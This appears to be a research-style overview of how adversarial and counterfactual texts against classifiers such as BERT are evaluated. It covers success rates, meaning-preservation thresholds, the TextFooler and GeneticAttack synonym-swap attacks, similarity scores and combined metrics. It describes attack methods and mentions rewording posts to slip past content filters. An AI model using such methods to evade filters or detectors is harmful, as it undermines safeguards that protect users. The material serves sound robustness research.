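# Measuring evasion and meaning preservation together in adversarial and counterfactual text

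## What adversarial and counterfactual texts are, and how each can fail

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Even when a classifier is accurate on ordinary text, a small change of wording sometimes changes its output. Researchers make such changes on purpose, either to find a classifier's errors or to explain its decisions.

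An adversarial example is a reworded text that a classifier gets wrong even though a reader still takes the same meaning from it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier trained on film reviews that correctly rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but rated it positive when "films" replaced "film". Some people have a practical reason to look for such rewordings. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) considers a writer who, after a content filter blocks a post, tries slightly different versions until one gets through.

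A counterfactual text explains a classifier's prediction by changing that prediction with as small an edit as possible. The edited words show what the prediction depended on. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, use the example "It is a fantastic moment". If replacing "fantastic" with "terrible" changes the prediction from positive to negative, the user learns that the classifier relied on "fantastic".

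For both adversarial and counterfactual texts, the target classifier is the model whose prediction the edit is meant to change. Evasion means that the classifier gives the edited text a different prediction from the original.

Adversarial and counterfactual texts are similar enough that some researchers have treated them as the same thing. Wang and colleagues define a counterfactual of a text x as the edited text c that minimises dist(x, c), the distance from the original, subject to f(c) = y′, where f is the classifier and y′ is the class the editor wants. A search for adversarial examples can use the same formula. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) separates the two with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. Such a classifier still has counterfactuals, because every input has a nearest input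 of another class, but it has no adversarial examples, because no edit can make it give a wrong answer. An adversarial text must therefore be misclassified, meaning that the prediction differs from the true label, which is usually the class that expert human judges would choose. A counterfactual doesn't have to be misclassified, and Wang and colleagues hold that it should ideally change the human reader's answer along with the classifier's.

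### Why text has no invisible change

Much of the early work on adversarial examples dealt with images, where an attacker can add so little noise to the pixels that the picture looks the same. Because the change is so small, nobody needs to check whether a photograph of a turtle still shows a turtle.

Text offers no such guarantee, because it consists of separate symbols and the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole one. Morris and colleagues note that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The closest equivalent to invisible noise is a look-alike character, such as a vertical bar for each "l" in "call" (an example from Przybyła and colleagues). But most edits to text are visible, and even a small one can greatly change the meaning. Adding a single "not", for example, reverses a sentence. Text is also harder to attack with a method that works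 on images, in which an attacker with access to a classifier's inner workings nudges each pixel value in the direction that most affects the output. The same nudge applied to the numbers that represent a word will usually land between words, at a point that corresponds to no real text.

The size of an edit therefore doesn't measure its effect on the reader. Someone has to check separately whether the text still means the same thing.

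### One film review, two edits

*Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens without that check, using a line from a positive film review, "It ranks among willams' best screen work" (the paper's spelling). Replacing "best" with "top" changes the target classifier's prediction from positive to negative, and so does replacing it with "worst".

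After the first edit the line is still praise, and the classifier has made a mistake. After the second it is a complaint, and "negative" is the correct answer. The attack has produced a different review, which the classifier has labelled correctly. Adding the two cases in which the prediction stays positive gives four possible outcomes:

| New word | Original label | True label after the edit | New prediction | Verdict on the attack |
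| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "top" | positive | positive | positive | Failed: the prediction did not change |
| "top" | positive | positive | negative | Succeeded: the meaning stayed and the classifier is wrong |
| "worst" | positive | negative | positive | Failed: the meaning changed and the prediction did not |
| "worst" | positive | negative | negative | Failed: the meaning changed and the classifier is right |

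The usual measure of an attack, the attack success rate, does not separate the second outcome from the fourth. It is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an edit that changes the prediction. Unless the experimenter adds a constraint, it does not measure whether the edit keeps the meaning. For example, if a classifier labels 900 reviews correctly and an attack finds a prediction-changing edit for 810 of them, the attack success rate is 90%. If 270 of those edits are of the "worst" kind, only 540 reviews yield a real adversarial example. The joint success rate, which is the share of attempted texts whose edit both changes the prediction and keeps the meaning, is then 60%. These numbers are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found that for some well-known attacks, most of the reported successes were of the "worst" kind.

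Zhou and colleagues use "misclassification" in two ways. Their formal definition applies it when the prediction for the edited text differs from the prediction for the original, f(c) ≠ f(x), so the "worst" edit with a negative prediction is a misclassification. Their table of the four outcomes instead compares the prediction with the edited text's true label, which makes the same prediction correct. The attack success rate follows the formal definition and therefore counts this correct prediction as an error.

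The edit between "best" and "worst" changes both the meaning and the label, but an edit can also change the meaning without changing the label. Preserving meaning requires the edited text to say what the original said, which is usually stricter than requiring that readers would still put it in the same class. In one attack that Przybyła and colleagues ran, the original sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to call the Trump administration firm with Russia. The classifier labelled it propaganda with about 95% certainty. The attack tried 26 rewordings and ended up replacing "Despite" with "Given", which the classifier labelled as free of propaganda with 55% certainty. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example with only a small change in meaning. The loaded phrase "hysteria of the left" is still there, so the propaganda label plausibly still applies.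 But "given" turns a contrast into a reason, so a strict reader could fairly say that the sentence makes a different argument.

### How a counterfactual fails

A counterfactual is meant to show what edit to the text would change the model's prediction, so its most obvious failure is to leave the prediction the same.

A counterfactual can also change the prediction but alter far more than it needs to. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give the example of a bank customer whose loan application a classifier has rejected. If $10,000 more income would have secured the loan, telling her that $50,000 more would have done so is true but not very useful. Superfluous changes can also mislead. Freiesleben imagines a loan counterfactual that includes a change of gender on top of the changes that matter. The applicant would conclude that gender had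 counted against her, when it had no effect on the prediction. An adversarial example, by contrast, can stray a little further from the original than necessary and still serve its purpose.

Minimality is how little a counterfactual changes beyond what is needed to change the prediction. Measuring it strictly requires knowing the smallest edit that would have worked. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with small tables of two to four features, such as age and education, turned into sentences. They asked each language model for a prediction on every combination of values, found the nearest combination that changed the prediction, and measured how far the model's own counterfactual overshot it. Nobody can list every possible rewording of a film review, so studies of ordinary text mostly measure closeness to the original instead.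 This is a looser measure of minimality, because a text may be far from the original when no smaller edit would have changed the classifier's prediction.

### Two meanings of "valid"

Researchers who study adversarial text and those who study counterfactual text both call a good edit "valid", but they mean different things by it. Zhou and colleagues use "validity" to mean that the edited text keeps the original meaning. Verma and colleagues call a counterfactual valid if the classifier puts it in the desired class, whether or not it keeps the original meaning.

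A valid adversarial example keeps the meaning, or at least the true label, while a valid counterfactual changes the prediction to the intended class. The edit from "best" to "worst" with a negative prediction is therefore an invalid adversarial example but a valid counterfactual. It is a rather good counterfactual, since it alters one word and changes the reader's answer too. A "validity of 90%" is ambiguous unless the type of text is named, because it could mean that 90% of the edits kept the meaning or that 90% changed the prediction.

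Usage also varies within the work on counterfactuals. *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for refining counterfactuals step by step, measures validity as the share of texts whose prediction changes. Wang and colleagues require the prediction to change to the desired class. The two definitions are equivalent when there are two classes, but with more, a text's prediction can change to a class other than the desired one. The survey also found that some researchers check the new class with human annotators or other models instead of the target classifier. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports the share of changed predictions as "faithfulness".

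### Characters, words, sentences

Edits can change characters, words, or whole sentences. Character edits misspell a word or swap in a similar-looking symbol, and rely on readers to correct the error easily. Word edits replace a few words, usually with synonyms from a thesaurus or suggestions from a language model; some add or remove words. Sentence edits paraphrase the whole text. Counterfactuals mostly use word and sentence edits, but these edits change the meaning, using an antonym, an inserted "not", or a complete rewrite by a large language model.

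The risk of changing the meaning depends on the size of the edit. A misspelling looks careless but seldom changes what a sentence says. A word proposed by a language model can fit the context but mean the opposite of the original, since "like" and "hate" can both fill the blank in "I ___ this movie". A paraphrase can keep the meaning but share almost no words with the original, so it is hard to score by comparing strings.

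### What the similarity scores compute

Reading thousands of edited texts is slow and expensive, so most studies use an automatic similarity score, which measures how close two texts are. Five such scores are common in this field.

Edit distance, in its usual form the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Przybyła and colleagues convert it to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Another score, chrF, is based on how many short runs of characters the two texts share. Neither score accounts for meaning. In the film review, changing "best" to "worst" takes three operations, while changing it to "top" takes four. The edit-distance scores for the full sentence are about 0.93 for "worst" and 0.90 for "top", so the edit that reverses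 the review is rated closer to the original.

The remaining three scores are meant to estimate similarity in meaning, and all can build on BERT, a language model that represents each word or word piece as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on its context. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapts BERT to produce one embedding for a whole sentence. The cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches each word or word piece to the most similar one in the other text, averages those similarities in each direction and combines the two averages. Its raw values fall in a narrow range, so a BERTScore of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the meaning survived. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) predicts the rating a person would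 give a pair of sentences, using a BERT model trained on millions of automatically altered Wikipedia sentences and then on human ratings of sentence pairs.

A more recent substitute for readers is a judge model, a language model prompted to rate how similar two texts are in meaning. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate this on a scale from 1 to 5.

A high similarity score is supposed to show that an adversarial example kept the original meaning. A counterfactual often has to change the meaning, so a high score there is supposed to show that little else changed. *iFlip* measures this minimality by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, while *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* uses edit distance.

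### The question and four answers to it

The requirements of evasion and closeness to the original conflict. Wang and colleagues note that counterfactual methods which stay closer to the original typically change fewer predictions. Evasion is also easier for an attacker who may rewrite freely. A method can look good on either requirement by sacrificing the other, so a test should measure both together.

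Morris and colleagues argue that an edit should count as a success only if it changes the prediction and also satisfies set linguistic constraints, such as one on meaning. Przybyła and colleagues prefer a combined score, which is zero if the prediction stays the same and otherwise the product of a BLEURT-based meaning score and a score based on edit distance. A third approach is to treat human judgment as the standard and rely on an automatic score only as far as it agrees with human readers. A fourth, common in work on counterfactuals, is to report the share of changed predictions and the closeness to the original separately, and let users decide how to weigh them.

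## The case for a required minimum of meaning preservation

For Morris and colleagues, an edit that changes the prediction but loses the meaning is a failed attack, however wrong the classifier's new answer is. Their definition has two parts. The goal function, G(F, x′), is true if the classifier F does what the attacker wants when it receives the edited text x′. The constraints, C₁ to Cₙ, are yes-or-no tests that compare x′ with the original text x. The attack succeeds only if

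G(F, x′) is true and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i.

The attacker may aim for any wrong class or one particular class. Evasion and meaning preservation are each judged yes or no, so extra evasion can't make up for lost meaning, and an edit that keeps the meaning perfectly counts the same as one that barely passes.

Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of constraint and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the semantic constraint because it alters the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" violates the grammar constraint, though the meaning is still clear. The overlap constraint limits how many characters or words may differ, which rules out "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day". "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but violates the non-suspicion constraint, since a reader may guess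 that someone has altered the line.

Not every attacker needs all four. A student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. People who share an illegal copy of a document don't mind if it looks altered, as long as they can read it. Morris and colleagues also give an example where a change preserves the meaning but not the label. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer.

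### How readers rated two well-known attacks

Morris and colleagues applied this definition to TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which ranks the words of a text by their influence on the prediction and replaces them in that order until the prediction changes. Alzantot and colleagues published GeneticAttack in 2018. It keeps a pool of edited texts and repeatedly combines and alters the best of them. Both attacks had high reported success rates, and their inventors claimed that the edits kept the meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* measured success by how far the classifier's accuracy fell, and also reported the share of changed words and a similarity score.

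Some of TextFooler's edits plainly changed the meaning. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". To find out how typical this was, Morris and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They randomly selected 100 successful edits for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten ratings per edit. The workers saw the original and edited text side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

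The wording of the question affects how people rate meaning preservation. Researchers had often asked how "similar" the two texts were, and Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made form with the same question. But people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Synonym attacks change only a few words, so this question makes them seem to preserve meaning better than they do. A worker could reasonably call the "best" and "worst" versions of a film review similar, but could hardly agree that the change preserved the meaning.

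Morris and colleagues required a mean rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a given pair, so ten ratings are a rough guide to any single edit. The averages over a hundred or more edits are steadier.

The edits also did poorly on grammar and non-suspicion. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When asked whether a sentence from a film review was real or computer-altered, workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

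### Finding the thresholds

During an attack, a program applies the meaning constraint by rejecting any edit whose similarity score falls below a threshold. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose two thresholds.

For single words, TextFooler accepted a replacement if the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings was at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues later asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the word pairs by cosine similarity in steps of 0.02 and chose a minimum of 0.9.

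The other threshold applies to whole passages. Morris and colleagues fixed the word threshold at 0.9 and ran the attack with minimum sentence-embedding similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, using a BERT model trained to compare sentences. Ten workers rated each of 100 edits at every level. The researchers chose 0.98, where the workers agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning.

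They then repeated TextFooler's search with both thresholds and the grammar checker, and named the result TFAdjusted. The target classifiers were BERT models trained on five datasets. IMDB and MR contain film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and SNLI and MNLI contain sentence pairs, for which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Dataset | Mean meaning rating, TextFooler | Mean meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
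| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The ratings rose to about 4, or just under 4 on Yelp. Workers also found the new edits harder to spot, correctly telling real from altered sentences 58.8% of the time. Morris and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. These success rates are from 2020 and describe synonym swaps against BERT, so they don't indicate how well a recent classifier withstands a recent attack.

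A strict threshold rejects good edits along with bad ones, so the fall of 71 points on IMDB does not show that 71% of the texts had only worthless edits. The threshold for word pairs is especially crude because each pair has one fixed score, whatever the context. "Top" and "best" get the same score in "best screen work", where "top" can replace "best", as in "best friend", where it can't.

Edits that preserved meaning better were more useful as training data. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the 9,595 film reviews in the MR training set, and TFAdjusted produced only 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. A likely reason is that when an edit reverses a review's sentiment but keeps the old label, the classifier is trained on a wrong label. Neither set made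 the classifier significantly harder to attack.

### Removing one constraint at a time

Morris and colleagues switched off each constraint in turn to see which mattered most. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Constraints in force | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MNLI | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5.3 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| All but the sentence threshold | 22.9 | 45.0 | 28.7 | 44.4 | 31.2 |
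| All but the word threshold | 74.6 | 87.1 | 52.9 | 82.7 | 69.8 |
| All but the grammar checker | 5.8 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 9.0 |

(The 14.3% for MNLI differs slightly from the 14.8% in the paper's main results.) The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, success on IMDB was 87.1%, slightly above TextFooler's original 85.0%, even though every edit still had to score at least 0.98 on sentence similarity and pass the grammar checker. The minimum for the whole passage looks strict, but it barely limited the attack by itself.

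The grammar checker made little difference, and *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that it enforced much. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. TFAdjusted's edits contain no errors that LanguageTool can detect, but they may still contain grammatical errors that it misses.

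Chiang and Lee also found that a stricter word threshold favours the errors that the checker misses. In the embeddings that TextFooler uses, two forms of one word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", tend to be closer than two real synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore removes synonyms first and leaves changed word endings. TFAdjusted made this kind of edit when it swapped "film" for "films" in the review that recommended the Philip Glass soundtrack. Such edits mostly keep the meaning, so the finding counts against the grammar constraint more than the meaning constraint. But it suggests that TFAdjusted mainly tests whether a classifier still works when word endings are wrong.

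### Better search or looser constraints

A required minimum also lets researchers compare attacks fairly. An attack consists of a search method and a set of constraints, and a new attack often changes both. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler's minimum similarity for word pairs was 0.5, while GeneticAttack's was 0.75. The higher success rate therefore does not by itself show that TextFooler's search method was better.

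Morris and colleagues separated the effect of the search method from that of the constraints by running TextFooler's and GeneticAttack's searches under the same constraints on 1,000 MR reviews. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, its search succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews and GeneticAttack's on 95.0%. Under strict constraints, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. GeneticAttack's older search did slightly better both times, so TextFooler's reported advantage came from its looser constraints. TextFooler's search is much faster, though, needing about 27 classifier queries per text under the strict constraints, while GeneticAttack's needed over 4,400.

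*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, compared ten search methods under three fixed sets of rules, each combining a source of replacement words with minimum similarity scores. Against BERT on Yelp, one simple search method succeeded on 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of the texts, depending only on the rules. The choice of search method mattered much less. Under the strictest rules the best method reached 47.2%, while under the loosest rules even a method that replaced words in random order reached 72.3%. A success rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret if the rules are not published with it.

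### The objection that thresholds are arbitrary

Someone has to choose the minimum. If it is 0.98, an edit that scores 0.981 counts in full and one that scores 0.979 doesn't count, although no reader could tell them apart. The right minimum also depends on the task. Changing "nearly 300 people" to "300 people" does no harm in a restaurant review, but it could make a news report false. If two studies use different minimums, their success rates measure different things. A combined score such as that of Przybyła and colleagues avoids the cutoff by giving each edit partial credit.

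Published attacks show how large the differences are. Chiang and Lee list the minimum sentence similarity that several attacks require. Most of these attacks measure similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), an older model that produces sentence embeddings.

| Attack | Minimum cosine similarity | Texts compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PWWS | none | none |
| CLARE | 0.7 (USE) | words around the swap, with the original |
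| BERT-Attack | 0.7 or lower, depending on the dataset | whole text, with the original |
| TextFooler | 0.878 (USE) | words around the swap, with the original |
| A2T | 0.9 (a smaller relative of BERT) | words around the swap, with the original |
| BAE | 0.936 (USE) | words around the swap, with the text before that swap |
| TFAdjusted | 0.98 (USE) | words around the swap, with the original |

It isn't even clear from these numbers which attack is stricter. BAE's 0.936 is higher than TextFooler's 0.878, but BAE compares each new version with the one just before it, so a series of swaps can each pass while the text drifts far from the original.

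Thresholds also tend to lose their justification when later papers reuse them. Chiang and Lee give TFAdjusted's threshold of 0.98 as a USE score, but Morris and colleagues describe finding it with a BERT model. No human ratings support 0.98 as a threshold for USE. Yoo and colleagues set a minimum of 0.9 for word similarity, BERTScore and USE, for the general reason that high thresholds encourage similar meanings, although the ratings had supported 0.9 only for word similarity.

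### How far calibration answers the objection

The natural reply is that a threshold isn't arbitrary if it is based on readers' judgments. A researcher can have people rate how well edits preserve meaning for the task at hand, set the minimum to match their ratings, and publish it with the success rate. Morris and colleagues did roughly this, though they acknowledge that their constraints won't suit every situation.

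*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) provides the best test of this reply, although it uses ordinary sentence pairs, not adversarial edits. Tacheny compared cosine similarities from six sentence-embedding models with human similarity ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8 had a mean human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another. A minimum of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the test pairs with the strictest model and 84.5% with the most lenient, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher. The objection is therefore right about raw scores, since the same score can mean "nearly equivalent" under one model and "barely related" under another.

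Tacheny's remedy is to translate each model's scores into human ratings with an increasing function g, fitted separately for each model to minimise Σ(hᵢ − g(sᵢ))², where sᵢ is the cosine similarity of pair i and hᵢ is its human rating. The simplest version is an S-shaped curve, g(s) = 1/(1 + e^−(as+b)), which has two parameters to fit, a and b. Because g never decreases, it changes the values without reversing the order of any two pairs.

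On new pairs from the same benchmark, calibration reduced the average gap between score and human rating from as much as 0.359 to 0.039 or less for every model. Before calibration, 29% to 73% of the pairs that passed a minimum score of 0.8 also had a human rating of at least 0.8, depending on the model. Afterwards, the share was 79% to 86% across all six models. Published thresholds could then be compared across similarity models, which answers a good part of the objection.

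However, the calibrated values did not carry over to other kinds of rating. On two datasets whose raters had judged how related two sentences were, the average gap rose again, to between 0.064 and 0.140. For three of the six models, it was larger than with no calibration. The mismatch was smallest near 0.8, so it is less of a problem for anyone setting a high minimum. Still, Tacheny advises calibrating on judgments that match one's own task, domain and language, which means collecting new ratings for a new task.

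Even after calibration, between one in seven and one in five of the accepted pairs fell short of the human standard. The error rate may be higher for an attack's output, because an attack searches through many edits for one that passes and may find one that causes errors in both the similarity model and the classifier. Having people rate the attack's own output, as Morris and colleagues did, is safer than relying on ratings of ordinary sentences.

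Even with good ratings, setting a minimum requires deciding whether it is worse to accept a bad pair or reject a good one. Precision is the share of pairs meeting the minimum that people also accept, and recall is the share of pairs people accept that meet the minimum. Raising the minimum usually improves precision and lowers recall. *Say It Another Way* (2025), which tests language models on paraphrased questions, weighted the two equally and arrived at a minimum of 0.75. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026), a study of sentence structure, gave precision more weight and chose 0.78, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.70.

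The losses from strictness can be much larger. To get clean paraphrases for training safety filters, *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used a threshold so strict that it found only about 6.5% of the truly equivalent pairs. That is sensible when collecting training data, where missing a paraphrase does little harm. In a test of an attack it would be a serious fault, because every good edit that the threshold rejects makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

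Calibration therefore makes a threshold defensible for one task and one similarity score. The objection is much weaker within a study that holds the constraints fixed, because all the attacks must meet the same threshold, but it remains strong when someone compares success rates from different papers.

### Thresholds in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent attack papers seldom meet the reply's standard. *SPARTA* (2025), which paraphrases the instructions given to models that mark objects in images, comes closest. It used paraphrases labelled by annotators to set its minimum cosine similarity at 0.825. But even a calibrated minimum can be a weak guarantee. Precision at that threshold was 0.671, so about a third of the accepted texts were not paraphrases in the annotators' judgment.

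Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, had a judge model rate similarity from 1 to 10 and required at least 6 when the judge was Llama-3-70B and 7 when it was GPT-4o. They based these minimums on how the models scored pairs, not on readers' judgments. Llama gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least 6, so 6 was the natural cutoff. But when they checked the results by hand, many texts from the simpler of their two attacks were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, even though Llama had rated them highly similar. The simpler attack succeeded more often on text-message spam, 74% against 64%, and the lenient judge may account for some of that lead.

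Sultana and colleagues report success rates at several thresholds, so readers can see how much the results depend on the threshold. They also ran the rival attacks without any similarity filter to let them work "at their full potential". This favours the rivals, so looser constraints can't explain Sultana and colleagues' lead, but the success rates being compared still mean different things.

In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.94 without referring to human ratings in the experimental setup. They also use it as a stopping rule. The attack replaces words until a stand-in classifier's output changes or the similarity falls to 0.94 or below, and then keeps the resulting text, so the final text can fall below the minimum. One component of the attack raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points and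 lowers average similarity by 0.01, a trade that Wang, Liang and colleagues call "well justified". Without calibration, we can't tell what a drop of 0.01 means to a reader. Morris and colleagues, using a different model, tested candidate thresholds that were only 0.01 apart.

Other papers limit the amount of change and handle meaning in a separate step. *SEP-Attack* (2026) sets a budget for the distance from the original text, exceeds it while replacing words, and then restores the original words that matter least to the attack. *PivotAttack* (2026) selects the candidate most similar to the original and skips any in which the share of changed words exceeds a limit h = min(h_max, h_base + B/L), where B is the number of queries the attack has left and L is the length of the text. The limit is looser when more queries remain, so two texts of equal length in the same experiment can have different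 limits.

Researchers still use TextFooler without the adjustment. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector for adversarial texts, names TextFooler, PWWS and BAE as state-of-the-art attacks. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used TextFooler to alter scientific papers that language models then reviewed. It measured a BERTScore of 0.9885 afterwards and described most such edits as faithful to the meaning. The readers in 2020 who judged TextFooler's edits to reviews were, on average, unsure whether the meaning was preserved. Because BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, a score this high doesn't alone show that the edits preserved meaning.

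*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from Morris and colleagues' definition. Its formal problem statement requires only that the prediction change and that the attack stay within a query limit. Similarity and fluency are part of the objective that the attack tries to maximise, so an edit with low similarity still counts as a success. Against BERT on MR, with a medium query limit, the attack succeeded on 93.57% of the texts, with an average similarity of 0.87. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of the edited reviews, and their labels matched the originals 70.4% of the time. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 66% of the attempts both changed the prediction and kept the label. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement about short reviews, but Guo and colleagues give no human figure for the unedited texts against which to check this.

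## The case for a single combined score

Several research groups have tried to avoid choosing a minimum similarity by combining evasion and similarity into one number. One group used the ratio of the two, another the sum, and a third the product. Each formula implies how much loss of meaning to accept for one more changed prediction.

### Dividing: Adversarial Gain

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, borrowed their measure from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems stable. An engineer calls a system's gain high if a small disturbance at the input causes a large change at the output. For a model f, an original text x and an edited text x′, the gain is

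gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′),

where D_in is a distance between the two texts and D_out a distance between the two outputs.

The formula doesn't limit the size of the edit, so an attacker may change the text heavily if the output changes proportionally more. Henderson and colleagues doubted that limits work, because rules such as "synonyms only" vary from task to task and don't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Even a tiny edit can justify a new answer if the sentence was on the border between two sentiments.

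For a classifier, D_out can be a step function, which is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 otherwise, or a graded measure of how far the predicted probabilities moved. For D_in, Henderson and colleagues either counted the changed words or subtracted the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings from the InferSent model from 1.

The ratio has no obvious threshold, so they compared each attack's gain with the gain between random pairs of unedited texts. If an edit's gain is well above that level, the model has probably made a mistake. On short film reviews, with gain computed from embeddings and graded outputs, the mean was 0.85 for unedited pairs and 13.75 for attacked texts.

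Henderson and colleagues give an example that uses the same line about "willams' best screen work" as the "best" and "worst" edits. An attack added the words "cram cheesy", and the predicted probability of a positive review fell from 1.00 to 0.34. The output changed by 0.31 and the text by 0.22, for a gain of 1.34. That is close to the ordinary level, so they conclude that the classifier may well be right, since a review that mentions "cheesy" may really be less favourable.

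That conclusion depends on the graded output. With a step function, the gain of any edit that changes the class is 1/D_in. The "cheesy" edit then has a gain of about 4.5, nearly four times the ordinary mean of 1.18 for that version of the measure. Every class-changing edit with a distance below about 0.85, or a cosine similarity above about 0.15, exceeds that mean, and almost any rewrite would be that similar to the original.

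Division also causes problems when the denominator is close to zero. In a test on news summaries, an attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a description of a government. Any reader would notice the difference, but the InferSent distance rounded to 0.00 and the gain was 4,693.82. A few such texts can dominate an average. For the step function with InferSent distances, the confidence interval for the mean gain ran from −3.96 to 42.5, although a ratio of two distances can't be negative. The ratio was most stable when D_in was the number of changed words, which ignores meaning but is at least one for any edited text. The interval then ran from 0.227 to 0.255.

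### Adding: source similarity plus damage to the translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, studied attacks on machine translation. A good attack, in their view, preserves the meaning of the source sentence and destroys the meaning of the translation. They measure the first part by s, the similarity between the original and edited source sentences. For the second part, let T₀ be the similarity between a human reference translation and the model's translation of the original, and T₁ the same similarity after the edit. The relative loss is

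d = (T₀ − T₁) / T₀, or 0 if the translation got no worse.

Dividing the loss by T₀ makes it comparable across languages. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 both count as a loss of 0.5. The combined score is S = s + d, and an attack succeeds if S > 1.

An attack succeeds when S > 1, which is equivalent to d > 1 − s. Since 1 − s is how much of the source the edit destroyed, the attack must damage the translation more than it damages the source. For example, an edit with s = 0.8 and d = 0.3 destroys 20% of the source and 30% of the translation's quality, so S is 1.1 and the attack succeeds. If d were 0.1, S would be 0.9 and the attack would fail.

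Michel and colleagues compared three attacks that each changed three words per sentence. One could use any replacement word, one was limited to words with similar embeddings, and one swapped letters inside words. These are the averages for French-to-English translation with one of their models:

| Attack | Source similarity (s) | Relative loss (d) | Sum (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any replacement word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
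| Words with similar embeddings | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack would have ranked first if attacks were judged only by damage to the translation. The letter swaps did slightly less damage but left the source much closer to the original, and they were the only attack whose average sum was consistently above 1 across models and languages.

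### Choosing a similarity score for the sum

The sum is reliable only if its similarity score is, so Michel and colleagues tested three candidates against human ratings. BLEU counts the runs of words that two texts share and does not count synonyms as matches. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word. The third candidate, chrF, compares sequences of characters.

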